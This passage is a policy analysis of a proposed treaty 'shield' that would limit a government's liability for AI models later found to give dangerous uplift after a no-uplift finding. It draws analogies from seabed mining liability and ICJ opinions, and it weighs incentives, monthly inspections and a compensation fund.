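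The law of the sea already shields a state that sponsors a seabed mining company from liability for damage caused by the company's violations, if the state has passed laws and taken administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. This protection depends on the state's system of supervision, whereas a no-uplift finding covers one model on one date. An AI agreement that closely followed this rule would protect a government with good laws and regular inspections, even if one of its companies' models was cleared and later found to give uplift.

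A time-limited shield would be simpler. For a set period after a test, the government would not be responsible for uplift that the test missed. The period could be four months for a model at a quarter of the danger threshold, matching the interval calculated earlier, and shorter for a model close to the threshold.

The best argument for a temporary shield from responsibility is that a third party can add a tool that makes a cleared model give uplift. Under a result rule, a careful government is in breach on the day a stranger publishes such a scaffold, and few governments would accept that risk. A shield would make the result rule work much like a diligence rule for a few months, after which the result rule would apply in full again. Under a diligence rule, the government already has a defence, but the shield would save it from arguing over whether four weeks of elicitation were enough. A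 government that discovers an error in its own finding could also report it without giving its rivals proof of a breach.

The shield seems to need some limits however long it lasts. It should cover claims about the past but never excuse a government from restricting a model it now knows to be dangerous. It should cover only what the testers examined, so a finding that a model gives beginners no uplift would not protect a government if the model turns out to help trained biologists. It should end early if the government learns, or should have learned, that the finding no longer holds.

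### Does a shield reward not looking?

A government that checks its models often will find problems sooner, and each discovery ends its protection and costs its companies sales, while a government that waits for the deadline keeps both the protection and the sales. The invented lapse rate of 0.17 a month used earlier illustrates the difference.

A six-month shield gives a government the same legal protection whether or not it checks the model during that time. Suppose one government checks its model every month, catches every lapse and makes the company fix it at once. Over the six months, users have a model with a lapsed finding for about half a month in total, on average. If another government does nothing until the shield expires, there is a 64 per cent chance that the finding lapses before then, and users have a model with a lapsed finding for about 2.2 months on average.

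This protection would also encourage short tests, since a two-day test would count as much as a two-month one unless the treaty set a minimum. Officials might prefer not to hear from embedded evaluators or worried employees, because a written warning would prove that they knew of the risk.

The law arguably already closes this gap in principle, because a government cannot escape responsibility by ignoring available information. In the Bosnian case, the duty to act arose when Serbia should normally have learned of the risk, and under the climate opinion, states must look for the relevant science. But an accuser must prove what the government should have known, usually without access to its files or to the model, so in practice a government would often still benefit from not knowing.

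The shield would work better if governments had to renew it each month. Each finding could protect a government for one month, extended to four as long as a neutral inspectorate's monthly test shows no change. If the government refuses or obstructs the test, the shield ends and it must prove that it took reasonable care. The ICJ's opinion treats the burden of proof in a roughly similar way. A state that fully complies with the climate treaties in good faith has probably met most of its customary duties, while a state that stays outside the treaties and does not cooperate has the "full burden" of showing that it meets those duties.

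A government that reports a problem it found itself should keep its protection for the earlier period. Otherwise, it would have a reason to hide what it learns between monthly tests. A ministry could still keep a secret version of Tern-4 from the inspectorate, but protection limited to the tested product would not cover that version.

Even a well-designed shield leaves an injured country without compensation from the state that cleared the model. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber identified the same gap for damage that neither the mining company nor its sponsoring state would have to pay for in full, and suggested a trust fund. An AI agreement could set up a similar fund, financed by the companies whose models the findings cover. The fund would still have to decide how much of the damage to attribute to a model that raised the attacker's chance of success from 18 to 20 per cent, but it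 could pay a share without proof that the attack would otherwise have failed.
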